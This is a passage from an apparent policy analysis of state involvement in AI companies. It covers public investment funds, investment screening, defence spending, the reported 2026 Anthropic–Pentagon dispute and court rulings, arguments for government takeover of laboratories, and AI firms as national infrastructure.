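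Britain is making many small investments instead of one big one. According to its website, the UK Sovereign AI Fund has £500 million and buys early-stage stakes on market terms. The site's main text gives a maximum of £10 million per stake, but its summary gives £20 million. Market terms normally give a minority investor regular information and a say in a few major decisions, but not control. The fund also offers fast-track visas, research contracts and up to a million chip-hours of public computing for each start-up. That is a useful amount of computing for a young company, roughly half of what SK Telecom used to train its A.X K1 model.

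Such small stakes would not have kept DeepMind in British ownership, since Google paid £400 million for it. They could help Britain produce more companies like DeepMind, and the visas and computing may matter as much to founders as the money.

### What state investors achieved in China

China is the best place to study how state investors behave because its national and local governments have run venture capital funds for years. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compares these funds with private ones and finds that government funds invested roughly $184 billion in more than 9,600 AI companies between 2000 and 2023, or about $19 million per company.

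The government funds spread their money more widely across the country than private funds did. They also chose companies that looked weaker at the time, by measures such as how much software they had produced. Those companies then improved faster than the private funds' choices. Private investors often invested after the government did, especially when a company's local government had backed it despite a weak record.

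Beraja and colleagues think local officials may know things about nearby companies that distant investors do not. Other investors could then take an official investment as a sign that the company is worth considering, so state venture capital would provide information as well as money.

The companies may have grown faster for reasons other than the officials' skill in choosing them. A weak company has more room to improve than a strong one, and a company with a state investor may win government contracts or avoid trouble with regulators. Private funds that expected such favours would then have good reason to invest too, even if the officials had chosen badly. Faster growth also does not prove that the state's money earned a good return, or that the companies would have failed without it.

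If the information explanation is right, it favours Britain's approach over Canada's. Private investors might learn something about an unknown start-up from a small public investment in it. Cohere already had more than 60 investors, according to *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026), so a Canadian investment reveals very little about its quality, though it does show that Ottawa wants the company to survive.

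### Proposals for public stakes in American AI laboratories

As far as is publicly known, the US government has not agreed to take a stake in any leading AI laboratory, but the idea has gained support from people who disagree on most other issues.

In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a public wealth fund that would give Americans a share in the growth AI produces, an idea he had been suggesting privately for some time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reports that on 2 June Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies' stock, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, with voting rights, board seats and dividends for the public. Lichtenberg also reports that three days later Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as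 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

In July, news emerged that OpenAI had made the US government a specific offer of shares. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as early. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* put the stake at 1 to 5 per cent and said OpenAI would donate the shares, so taxpayers would pay nothing. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) said Altman wanted other leading AI companies to give 5 per cent as well. Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

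Trump most recently discussed his plans publicly in an interview on 28 September. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* that he ruled out nationalising the laboratories. Asked why the government did not take shares in them as it had in Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that."

The simplest argument for a stake is that the public should share in the gains. If AI destroys jobs and makes a few companies enormously valuable, people who own no shares will suffer much of the harm and see little of the benefit. But a 5 per cent stake in a company worth $1 trillion would be worth $50 billion, or only about $150 for each American. Sanders's 50 per cent would be worth ten times as much at the same valuation, but investors who had just lost half their shares would probably pay less for new ones.

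Supporters also hope that ownership would give the public influence over how companies develop AI. That depends on the rights attached to the shares. Sanders wants votes and board seats, while a stake like the one the government holds in Intel would give it less formal influence than many private investors have. The US government can regulate AI companies without owning them, so influence is a fairly weak reason to take a passive stake.

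Critics object that the government would profit from companies it regulates, a conflict that *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) also raises. The federal government already does so to some extent, because it taxes corporate profits at 21 per cent, but that tax applies to every company. A stake in OpenAI alone would give officials a reason to favour OpenAI over its competitors. Altman's plan for all the leading companies to contribute would deal with that problem, but officials would still have a reason to protect those companies from newcomers and from costly safety rules. A separate fund with no say in regulation would help if politicians did not interfere with it.

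Lichtenberg suspects that a government stake would be a disguised rescue. OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, and xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. This is a good objection to buying shares with public money but a poor one to accepting them as a gift, since OpenAI would get no cash. The danger would come later, if OpenAI ran short of money and the government had to choose between rescuing it and explaining to voters why their shares were worthless.

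David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected for a different reason. He warned that nationalisation would speed up the merging of companies and government that was already under way, and that America could end up with something like a Chinese social credit system. A passive 5 per cent stake would not do this by itself. His warning applies more strongly to a large stake with board seats, particularly in a company whose products millions of people confide in.

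### How governments vet private investment

Screening gives a government the right to examine a private deal, impose conditions and, if its concerns remain, block or reverse the deal. The company has fewer investors to choose from and often has to wait several months. It may also get a lower price because fewer buyers can bid. Inbound screening covers foreigners who invest in the country, and outbound screening covers domestic investors who put money into foreign companies.

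| | Foreign money coming in | Domestic money going out |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A committee reviews deals and sets conditions; the president can block or reverse them | The Treasury bans some investments in Chinese AI and requires notice of others |
| European Union | Member states decide; the European Commission can give an opinion | The Commission has asked members to review investments but cannot block them |
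| China | An office led by the state planning agency can prohibit a deal, and its decision is final | Companies must register overseas investments or seek approval for them |

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, long dealt mainly with takeovers. A 2018 law extended its reach to small stakes in companies with critical technology, if the investor would get a board seat, a say in important decisions or non-public technical information. A full review can take 90 days, after which the president has another 15 to decide. Many companies accept conditions or withdraw before then.

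These powers extend even to investments that are small by the industry's standards and come from friendly countries. In 2022 Prosperity7, a fund belonging to the Saudi oil company Aramco, led a $25 million investment in Rain AI, a Californian start-up that designed AI chips and whose investors included Altman. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that the US government had required Prosperity7 to sell its shares after a CFIUS review. The US government has since become keener on Gulf money, and the Emirati investor MGX joined the Stargate data-centre project in 2025. A presidential memorandum that February promised quicker approval for investors from allied countries if they kept their distance from America's adversaries. Foreign investors' access to American AI companies therefore depends partly on their relations with China.

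Outbound screening is newer. American rules that took effect in January 2025 bar Americans from investing in a Chinese company that develops an AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or one meant for military or mass-surveillance use. Investors must notify the Treasury if the model is trained with more than 10²³ operations. China has plenty of its own money, so the rules are mainly meant to deny Chinese companies the contacts, advice and reputation that come with a well-known American investor.

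The American and Chinese governments both questioned deals involving the start-up Manus. In 2025 the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company, and Semafor reported that the Treasury had asked Benchmark whether the new rules applied. The answer was unclear, because Manus had Chinese founders but built its product on other companies' models. After Manus was sold to Meta, the Chinese commerce ministry began examining whether the start-up had complied with its rules on technology exports and overseas investment. China eventually reversed the sale, which suggests that a start-up cannot easily escape screening by moving to Singapore, as Manus had.

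The EU has been slower, mainly because its member states are responsible for their own national security. Its 2019 screening law set up a system for sharing information but let each country decide whether to screen investments. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed on a revision that would require every member to screen foreign investment in sensitive fields, including AI and chips.

Investment screening supports the prediction that security officials will increasingly decide who may invest in AI. It gives less support to the prediction that AI development will be organised around several states. The United States can refuse a Saudi fund without leaving American companies short of capital, because they have many other investors. Canadian companies have fewer, and if Canada turned away foreign investors, Cohere would lose Nvidia and Schwarz Group. A middle power that screens strictly can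 keep its AI companies at home, but may have to fund them itself.

### Whether defence money helps smaller countries catch up

Private investment in defence has followed military budgets, which rose sharply after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. EU members spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly twice as much as a decade earlier. Chatham House reports that defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion in venture capital between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. Private defence investment of all kinds exceeded $48 billion that year. Europe gained at least five specialist defence-technology funds, bringing its total to 13.

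Defence spending gives a government influence over a start-up as its main customer, but no shares and no veto over its investors. The government usually also decides which foreign customers the start-up can sell to, because weapons exports need licences. A start-up that relies on defence therefore has less choice of customers, and its income depends on a budget that politicians can cut.

Bego argues that defence spending could help smaller countries catch up in AI. Silicon Valley grew on military contracts, and governments can be early customers for companies that private buyers do not yet trust. Clusters of defence companies attract engineers, who later take their ideas and skills to civilian ones. Bego also thinks that combat experience can make up for a lack of money, since Ukrainian engineers test drones in battle and improve them quickly. Several reports rate Ukrainian AI and drone systems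 above Western ones, and Gulf states and the US military have called in Ukrainian specialists to help against Iranian drones. Israel, whose technology workers have often served in its armed forces, ranks seventh in AI by some measures, though it is 29th by GDP.

The investment figures support this argument less than they first seem to. Venture investment in dual-use AI in the EU grew by around 80 per cent between 2024 and 2025, but the combined American and European total for defence start-ups more than doubled. If the two estimates covered the same kinds of company, American investment must have grown faster than European investment, widening the gap. They probably do not match exactly, so the gap may not have widened, but the 80 per cent rise alone does not show that Europe is catching up. Bego accepts that Europe started from a low base and that American investment is still about three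 times that of Europe's NATO members combined.

Bego's examples are also mostly successes. Saudi Arabia has long been one of the world's biggest military spenders, but it has bought most of its advanced weapons abroad and has not become a leader in military technology. Israel and South Korea had skilled engineers, domestic suppliers and decades of serious threats from their neighbours. If a country only raises its defence budget, much of the money may go to American companies.

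Even where the money stays at home, it mostly pays for things other than frontier models. A modest company can build the small model a drone needs to recognise a target when the enemy is jamming its radio link. A frontier model needs far more computing than defence start-ups can afford. Their $7.7 billion was less than 3 per cent of what the biggest American technology companies spent on AI infrastructure in 2025. Bego's premise is therefore persuasive for military applications, where Ukraine is already a leading centre, but it gives little reason to expect a third pole unless a government also uses its defence budget to pay for chips and general-purpose models.

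### Whether falling valuations would help them

Bego also considers what would happen if investors have overpaid for AI. American companies attracted about 75 per cent of the world's venture investment in AI in 2025, against 6 per cent for the EU and 5 per cent each for Britain and China. Deutsche Bank estimated that the major AI companies would have to make up a shortfall of around $800 billion by 2028 to recover their investments. If valuations fell, customers might turn to cheaper open-weight models. Countries that had spent less would have smaller losses, and could buy unwanted equipment and hire unemployed engineers at low prices.

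DeepSeek's R1 caused a brief market panic in January 2025 because it came close to the best American models at much lower cost. Investors soon regained confidence. Chatham House cites projections that the largest American companies' infrastructure spending would rise from at least $300 billion in 2025 to $700 billion in 2026. Revenue has also grown faster than many sceptics expected. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's was approaching $47 billion a year by May 2026, 47 times its level in early 2025, and that the company was on course for its first profitable quarter. A crash could still happen, although the panic over R1 did not cause one.

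If AI investment crashed, smaller countries might well find bargains. After the dot-com crash of the early 2000s, an Indian company, VSNL, bought a worldwide network of undersea cables for $130 million, a small fraction of what it had cost to build. But cables last for decades, whereas a country that bought second-hand AI chips would soon need more. A crash would slow the growth of global compute, which would keep the chips useful for longer, but the best chips would still come from the same few suppliers.

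Engineers might be easier to attract. Bego notes that in 2026, for the first time, more technology workers left the United States for Europe than moved the other way. Mass redundancies in California would increase the number leaving, though the surviving American companies would also be hiring.

A crash would also put the national champions of smaller countries in serious danger. Google and Microsoft can pay for AI with profits from their other businesses, but Cohere and Mistral, like OpenAI and Anthropic, depend on investors and would struggle to raise money. As Bego acknowledges, the American giants could easily be the corporate winners, because they would buy up rivals and equipment cheaply. Ordinary businesses in France or India would still gain from cheap computing and free models, so a crash would be better for countries as users of AI than as developers.

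China would probably be the least exposed to a fall in AI valuations. Of an estimated $98 billion invested in AI there in 2025, about $56 billion came from the government, which can keep spending when private investors lose interest. China's open-weight models would also attract customers who could no longer afford American ones. A fall in valuations might therefore strengthen China as the second pole without creating a third. To become a third pole, a middle power would need a government that kept paying for frontier development after private investors had left. Canada has made no such commitment. Its C$1.6 billion is less than a quarter of what Cohere wants to raise, and most of the rest is expected to come from private investors.

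## How governments direct AI firms through contracts and compulsion

A government can direct an AI company without owning any of it. It can offer the company a contract, invite it into a research programme, bar it from government work or give it a legally binding order. A company that turns down a contract or an invitation usually loses only that business. A company barred from government work can still refuse the government's terms, but it may lose other customers too. A company given a legal order must obey or go to court. During 2026 the US government used or threatened most of these measures against one company, Anthropic.

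### Contracts

In the summer of 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Such an agreement binds a company only to terms it has accepted, and the most contentious terms for AI concern how the customer may use it. An army that buys a lorry can drive it anywhere, but AI developers usually require customers to accept a usage policy that forbids certain applications.

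Contract money gives the Pentagon little power over a leading laboratory. Anthropic's two-year agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.2 per cent of the company's yearly revenue at its May 2026 rate.

Government contracts can be worth more to a company when they provide data. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, studies companies that sell facial recognition to Chinese police forces. Police forces with many cameras give their contractors far more video to train software on than those with few. The paper compares how companies' output changed after data-rich and data-poor contracts. Companies with data-rich contracts went on to produce substantially more software for commercial customers, which suggests that they reused what they had learned from police video.

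The design accounts for the fact that any official contract brings money and prestige. It is less able to rule out the possibility that cities with many cameras also choose better companies, though the companies were not already pulling ahead before they won the contracts.

*AI-tocracy* (2023), a companion study with Andrew Kao, added data on protests. Local unrest led police to buy more facial recognition, and these purchases reduced later unrest. The contractors then produced more software for both government and commercial customers and became more likely to export, so the purchases benefited both the state and the firms. The finding may not apply to today's frontier models. These learn mostly from text and computer code, so police video would help their developers much less.

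### Shared research programmes

The main American example of a shared research programme is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy and other science agencies to use AI in research and to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and data in one platform. An executive order binds government agencies, not private companies, so companies take part through negotiated agreements.

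Representatives of 24 technology companies, including Nvidia, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, attended the first official meeting (Long, 2025, *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives*). The companies can gain access to scientific data and to scientists who can test their models on hard problems. The government gains some influence over which problems the companies work on. This is a weak means of control because a company that dislikes the arrangement can leave, although leaving would become harder if its own research came to rely on the laboratories.

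### Exclusion from procurement

American agencies can suspend or debar a contractor, usually for fraud or bad work, and the contractor normally gets a warning and a chance to reply. Two other laws let the defence secretary act faster against a "supply chain risk". Congress wrote them with hacked or counterfeit equipment in mind.

| | Section 3252 (passed in 2010) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
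|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the risk is | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a national security system | A wider list that includes "manipulating" a product so as to deny its function |
| Notice to the company | The law does not require advance notice | Advance notice, unless the matter is urgent |
| Where the company can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |

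Under section 3252, the secretary must also find in writing that no less intrusive measure would work, and tell Congress which alternatives the department considered. Neither law makes it a crime to refuse the government's terms. But exclusion can affect far more than the company's own contracts, because other defence contractors may have to remove its products from systems they build for the military.

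### Compulsory powers

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law from 1950, contains the best-known compulsory powers. Its first title lets the president put a government order ahead of a company's other orders, and wilful refusal is a crime. Other parts let the government pay companies to expand production and require them to provide information. President Biden used the information power in 2023 to make AI developers report on the training of very large models. Congress must periodically renew most of the Act.

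No court has decided how far the Act applies to AI. The Pentagon could probably use the Act to have its order filled first for a model that a company already sells. It is less clear that the Pentagon could demand the model without its usage policy, or retrained to behave differently. The Act's regulations let a supplier refuse an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its usual terms of sale. The government could reply that the Act itself is broader than the regulations, which the government can change.

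China's compulsory powers are wider on paper. Its 2017 intelligence law requires every organisation to assist state intelligence work, but outsiders know little about how often officials invoke it.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

Before their dispute, the Pentagon was a satisfied customer of Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts largely undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon cleared the company to support top-secret work. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but forbade "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

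The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

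Anthropic objected to the use of Claude in autonomous weapons, arguing that it was not reliable enough. It also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with the technology. An agency can lawfully buy a lot of data about people's movements and habits, and AI could combine this into profiles of almost everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

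Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If so, the two sides disagreed less about what the military should do than about who should decide. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. For Anthropic this was an offer of flexibility, but a commander could reasonably see it as giving a private company a veto.

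Another incident worsened relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post on the later appeal, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use.

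On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a risk under both supply chain laws. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

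More than a hundred business customers, many of them alarmed, contacted Anthropic about the designation. The company estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, many times the value of its Pentagon agreement.

### The ruling against the first designation

Anthropic sued in San Francisco over the section 3252 designation and the wider bans. Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. Lin held that the law covers covert sabotage by an adversary, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had failed to give Anthropic a fair hearing and had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism of the government.

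The evidence of retaliation was fairly strong. Michael wrote the four-page memorandum justifying the designation one business day after Hegseth had announced it, and complained in it that Anthropic had become hostile "through the press". Two days later, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April officials held talks with Anthropic about Mythos, its new model with unusual hacking ability. The National Security Agency began using the model, according to press reports.

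Lin also thought it telling that Hegseth had considered using the Defense Production Act, because that would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security days before calling it a threat. This part of the argument is weaker, because an army can badly need a product and still distrust the company that makes it, and that distrust is more serious when the army depends on the product.

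The technical evidence also supported Anthropic. The company cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude, and it cannot change or switch off a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. Michael had at first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later the government was arguing only that the company might tamper with future versions. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do that.

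In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, defends the Pentagon's position. It accepts that courts can review national security claims and that companies can criticise the government or decline its business. But it argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. This is a good argument for buying from another supplier, but a weaker one for telling every defence contractor to stop dealing with Anthropic. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to switch suppliers, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so.

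### The ruling that upheld the second

The challenge under the 2018 law went directly to the D.C. Circuit, which refused in April to suspend that designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military procurement during a conflict.

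On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes what Claude will and will not do whenever it trains a new version, and this can deny the military a function it needs. The majority was not persuaded by the company's inability to reach models already in use, because the Pentagon cannot use old versions indefinitely. Katsas was particularly concerned that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

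The majority also held that Hegseth could exclude Anthropic entirely instead of investigating every contractor's use of Claude. It found that any failure to give advance notice had done no harm, since Anthropic had later put its case to the department and lost. The majority agreed that Anthropic's campaigning on AI safety is protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

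Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she read the word as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress had not meant the law to reach a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She also pointed out that, under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

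The two courts' readings of the supply chain laws can both be right, because the laws' definitions differ. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The courts' findings on motive are much harder to reconcile. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority saw a contract dispute.

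The majority's concern about failures in battle is reasonable, since a soldier whose software refuses an instruction is in danger whatever the developer's motives. But under its reading of the law, a future secretary could apply the label to almost any developer of a closed model, because they all decide through training what their models will refuse to do.

### Where the case stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was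 still pending in November. Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, reports that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's decision.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and those that contractors build for it. Lin's ruling blocks the bans on civilian agencies using Anthropic's products and on contractors doing unrelated business with the company.

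### What other laboratories agreed to

Hegseth told Amodei in February that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. By then xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work. OpenAI announced its own agreement on the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. OpenAI said the agreement allowed all lawful purposes but ruled out using its models for domestic mass surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. It would run the models only in the cloud, keep its own safeguards on them and involve staff with security clearances. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans. Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff.

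OpenAI obtained limits that looked like Anthropic's but accepted the clause that Anthropic had refused. How much these limits restrict the Pentagon depends on the contract's exact wording, because a limit that only repeats existing law stops applying if the law changes. OpenAI's technical safeguards could matter more, but a safeguard that makes a model refuse a lawful military request is close to what the majority in Washington called a supply chain risk. OpenAI may therefore have less protection from a later dispute than its contract suggests.

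Employees of two rival companies, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic. Those companies' willingness to sign the Pentagon's terms is therefore poor evidence of what their engineers think. Technology trade associations also filed briefs for Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket lists only one brief for the Pentagon, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute.

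### Whether the case shows alignment

Anthropic kept its two limits, and the Pentagon would not drop its clause. As a result, the company lost business and the Pentagon lost a product whose "exquisite capabilities" Hegseth had praised.

Anthropic still cooperated with other parts of the government, working with security agencies on Mythos and obeying the June directive to cut off foreign users. Lin even thought the government would have quietly made a deal after punishing the company in public. Anthropic and the US government appear to share many aims but disagree sharply about who has the final say over military use. Their relationship has survived so far but is too unstable to count as a lasting arrangement.

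Anthropic had much more freedom to refuse than the Chinese companies that sell to the police, but other American companies may have learned from its losses to give in quietly.

### The argument that governments will take over the laboratories

Some writers think contracts and bans are only an early stage. The best-known version of this argument is *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expected a US government project to build advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. He assumed that AI would match human researchers by about 2027 and then speed up its own development until it far surpassed them. This remains uncertain, but the government's renewed interest in Anthropic after Mythos appeared shows how quickly a new capability can change officials' priorities.

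Aschenbrenner's next premise is that such AI would give its owner an overwhelming military advantage. Governments would then care about the technology as they care about nuclear weapons. The advantage might be smaller if rivals were only months behind, or if armies took years to adopt the new systems.

He also argues that private laboratories cannot protect their models from foreign spies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the consultancy Gladstone AI, supports this with interviews and examples. One attack costing about $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for at least six months, and many essential parts come from China. Gladstone AI concludes that any national project would need strong security from the start, because adding it later would be too slow. This is a good case for strict security standards, which a government can impose on a private company, but a weaker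 one for a takeover, since Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project even though the army ran it.

The last premise is that private executives should not command such a weapon. Hegseth said much the same about Anthropic, and many people who disliked his methods would agree that elected governments should control armed force. But a government can control a weapon without owning the company that makes it. Aschenbrenner accepts this and expects an arrangement closer to the Pentagon's relationship with aircraft manufacturers than to outright seizure.

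US law is a serious obstacle to a forced takeover. In 1952 the Supreme Court overturned President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. The Constitution also requires fair compensation for private property, which for a leading AI company could run to hundreds of billions of dollars. But Congress could authorise a takeover and fund the compensation. The government took control of the railways in the First World War with authority from Congress, and returned them in 1920.

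The staff might be harder to acquire than the company. Researchers can resign, and the foreign citizens among them would have trouble getting security clearance. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Researchers who felt the same about China might stay, especially if a contractor still paid their salaries. The briefs from OpenAI and Google employees suggest that some would leave.

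The government's competence is also in doubt. In the Anthropic case, the Pentagon took its risk assessment from the wrong official under its own regulations, and it dropped a central technical claim within a week. However, the government has overseen nuclear weapons laboratories for decades, mostly by paying contractors to run them. A similar arrangement would probably work better for an AI company than having civil servants run it.

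*Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) describes full public ownership as unlikely and predicts that the US government will add one form of control after another as its security concerns grow. Events in 2026 fit this prediction better than they fit a takeover. The government barred a company from military systems, restricted sales to foreigners and discussed taking shares. It also agreed a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

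The prediction is easy to confirm, though, because almost any new rule can count as control. A harder test would be whether the government can make a laboratory do something the laboratory has openly refused to do. The government threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic, then chose to exclude the company instead.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. The name follows an order telling the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*. Days earlier the White House had announced an executive order and an accord with the industry, and the vice president had praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies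 rather than regulate them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

The Force's leaders include Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force is to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. But Trump did not say what powers it would have or who would oversee it, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

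A president can set up a task force by announcement but cannot give it powers that Congress has not granted. The Force can therefore bring agencies together, settle their disputes and advise the president, but it cannot license a model or seize a laboratory on its own authority. Its members keep the powers of their own offices, so the Federal Trade Commission can still demand documents from companies and take them to court over unfair practices. The Force could also recommend that the president use the Defense Production Act, and using it would probably lead to the court case that Anthropic's exclusion avoided.

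## When an AI firm becomes national infrastructure

The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic because it had other suppliers and could take 180 days to remove Claude. Even so, CFR notes that the American military was using Claude to support operations in Iran when the Pentagon labelled the company a risk. A government with only one possible supplier would have far less freedom to quarrel with it. People who compare an AI company to a power grid or a water company have this situation in mind.

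An AI firm is comparable to national infrastructure if many essential functions depend on it, nothing can replace it quickly, and the state or the owner accepts a duty to keep it running. Without that duty, the country depends dangerously on the firm, but the firm is not really infrastructure, because nobody has to act when the service stops.

A large supplier need not meet any of these conditions. It may sell a government thousands of laptops a year, but the government can buy the next batch elsewhere. A regulated utility, such as a water company, must usually serve everyone in its area on terms that a regulator supervises. Governments label something critical infrastructure when its loss would seriously harm the country. The label often brings security duties and official help, but seldom an obligation to serve every customer.

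### Data centres, clouds and models

Data centres meet the first two conditions. According to the UK government policy paper *Data centres*, 62 per cent of large British businesses rely on data-centre services, and ten operators earn 80 per cent of the industry's revenue. In July 2022 two data centres serving a National Health Service trust failed during a heatwave. Most clinical computer systems at three hospitals stopped working, and the trust spent an unplanned £1.4 million on technology. A new data centre takes years to build, so a customer who loses one has to find space in an existing one.

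Cloud services are hard to replace because a customer's software often relies on one company's databases and security tools, and engineers may need months to rewrite it for another. Many customers also share the same few clouds, so one failure can stop banks, shops and ministries at once.

Models are easier to replace, because several companies sell models of similar ability and software can often switch between them with modest changes. Fewer essential functions depend on them so far, though this is changing quickly. Developers mostly have no duty to keep providing a model. They routinely retire old ones, and their terms usually let them suspend customers. Microsoft's promise to fight suspension orders in court is a step towards accepting such a duty, but it concerns cloud services in Europe.

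An AI company can be infrastructure in one of its businesses and an ordinary supplier in another. Google's cloud fits the term better than its Gemini models do. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their computing power, so their customers also depend on a cloud company.

### What the law requires

Britain recognised its dependence on data centres in 2024 by designating them critical national infrastructure, the same status as water and energy. The designation did not give anyone a duty to keep them running, and the UK government acknowledges that they still had no minimum requirements for cyber security or resilience.

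The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add duties for operators of data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if a company uses the centre only for itself. Operators would have to manage risks, limit the effects of failures and answer to Ofcom, the communications regulator, which could inspect sites and impose fines. They would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and give a fuller account within 72, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The Bill was not yet law in early December, and the House of Lords was due to consider it again on the 7th.

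These security duties, somewhat like those Britain places on utilities, would make a breakdown less likely. An operator could still close a site or refuse to serve a customer, as an ordinary business can.

Singapore's parliament passed a Digital Infrastructure Bill in October 2026 that requires a licence for data centres using at least 10 megawatts and for cloud companies earning an average of S$100 million a year from local users. Lee (2026) reports in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need a licence. Licence holders must have plans for continuing essential operations and recovering from disasters. The regulator can fine them up to S$1 million or 10 per cent of their turnover in Singapore.

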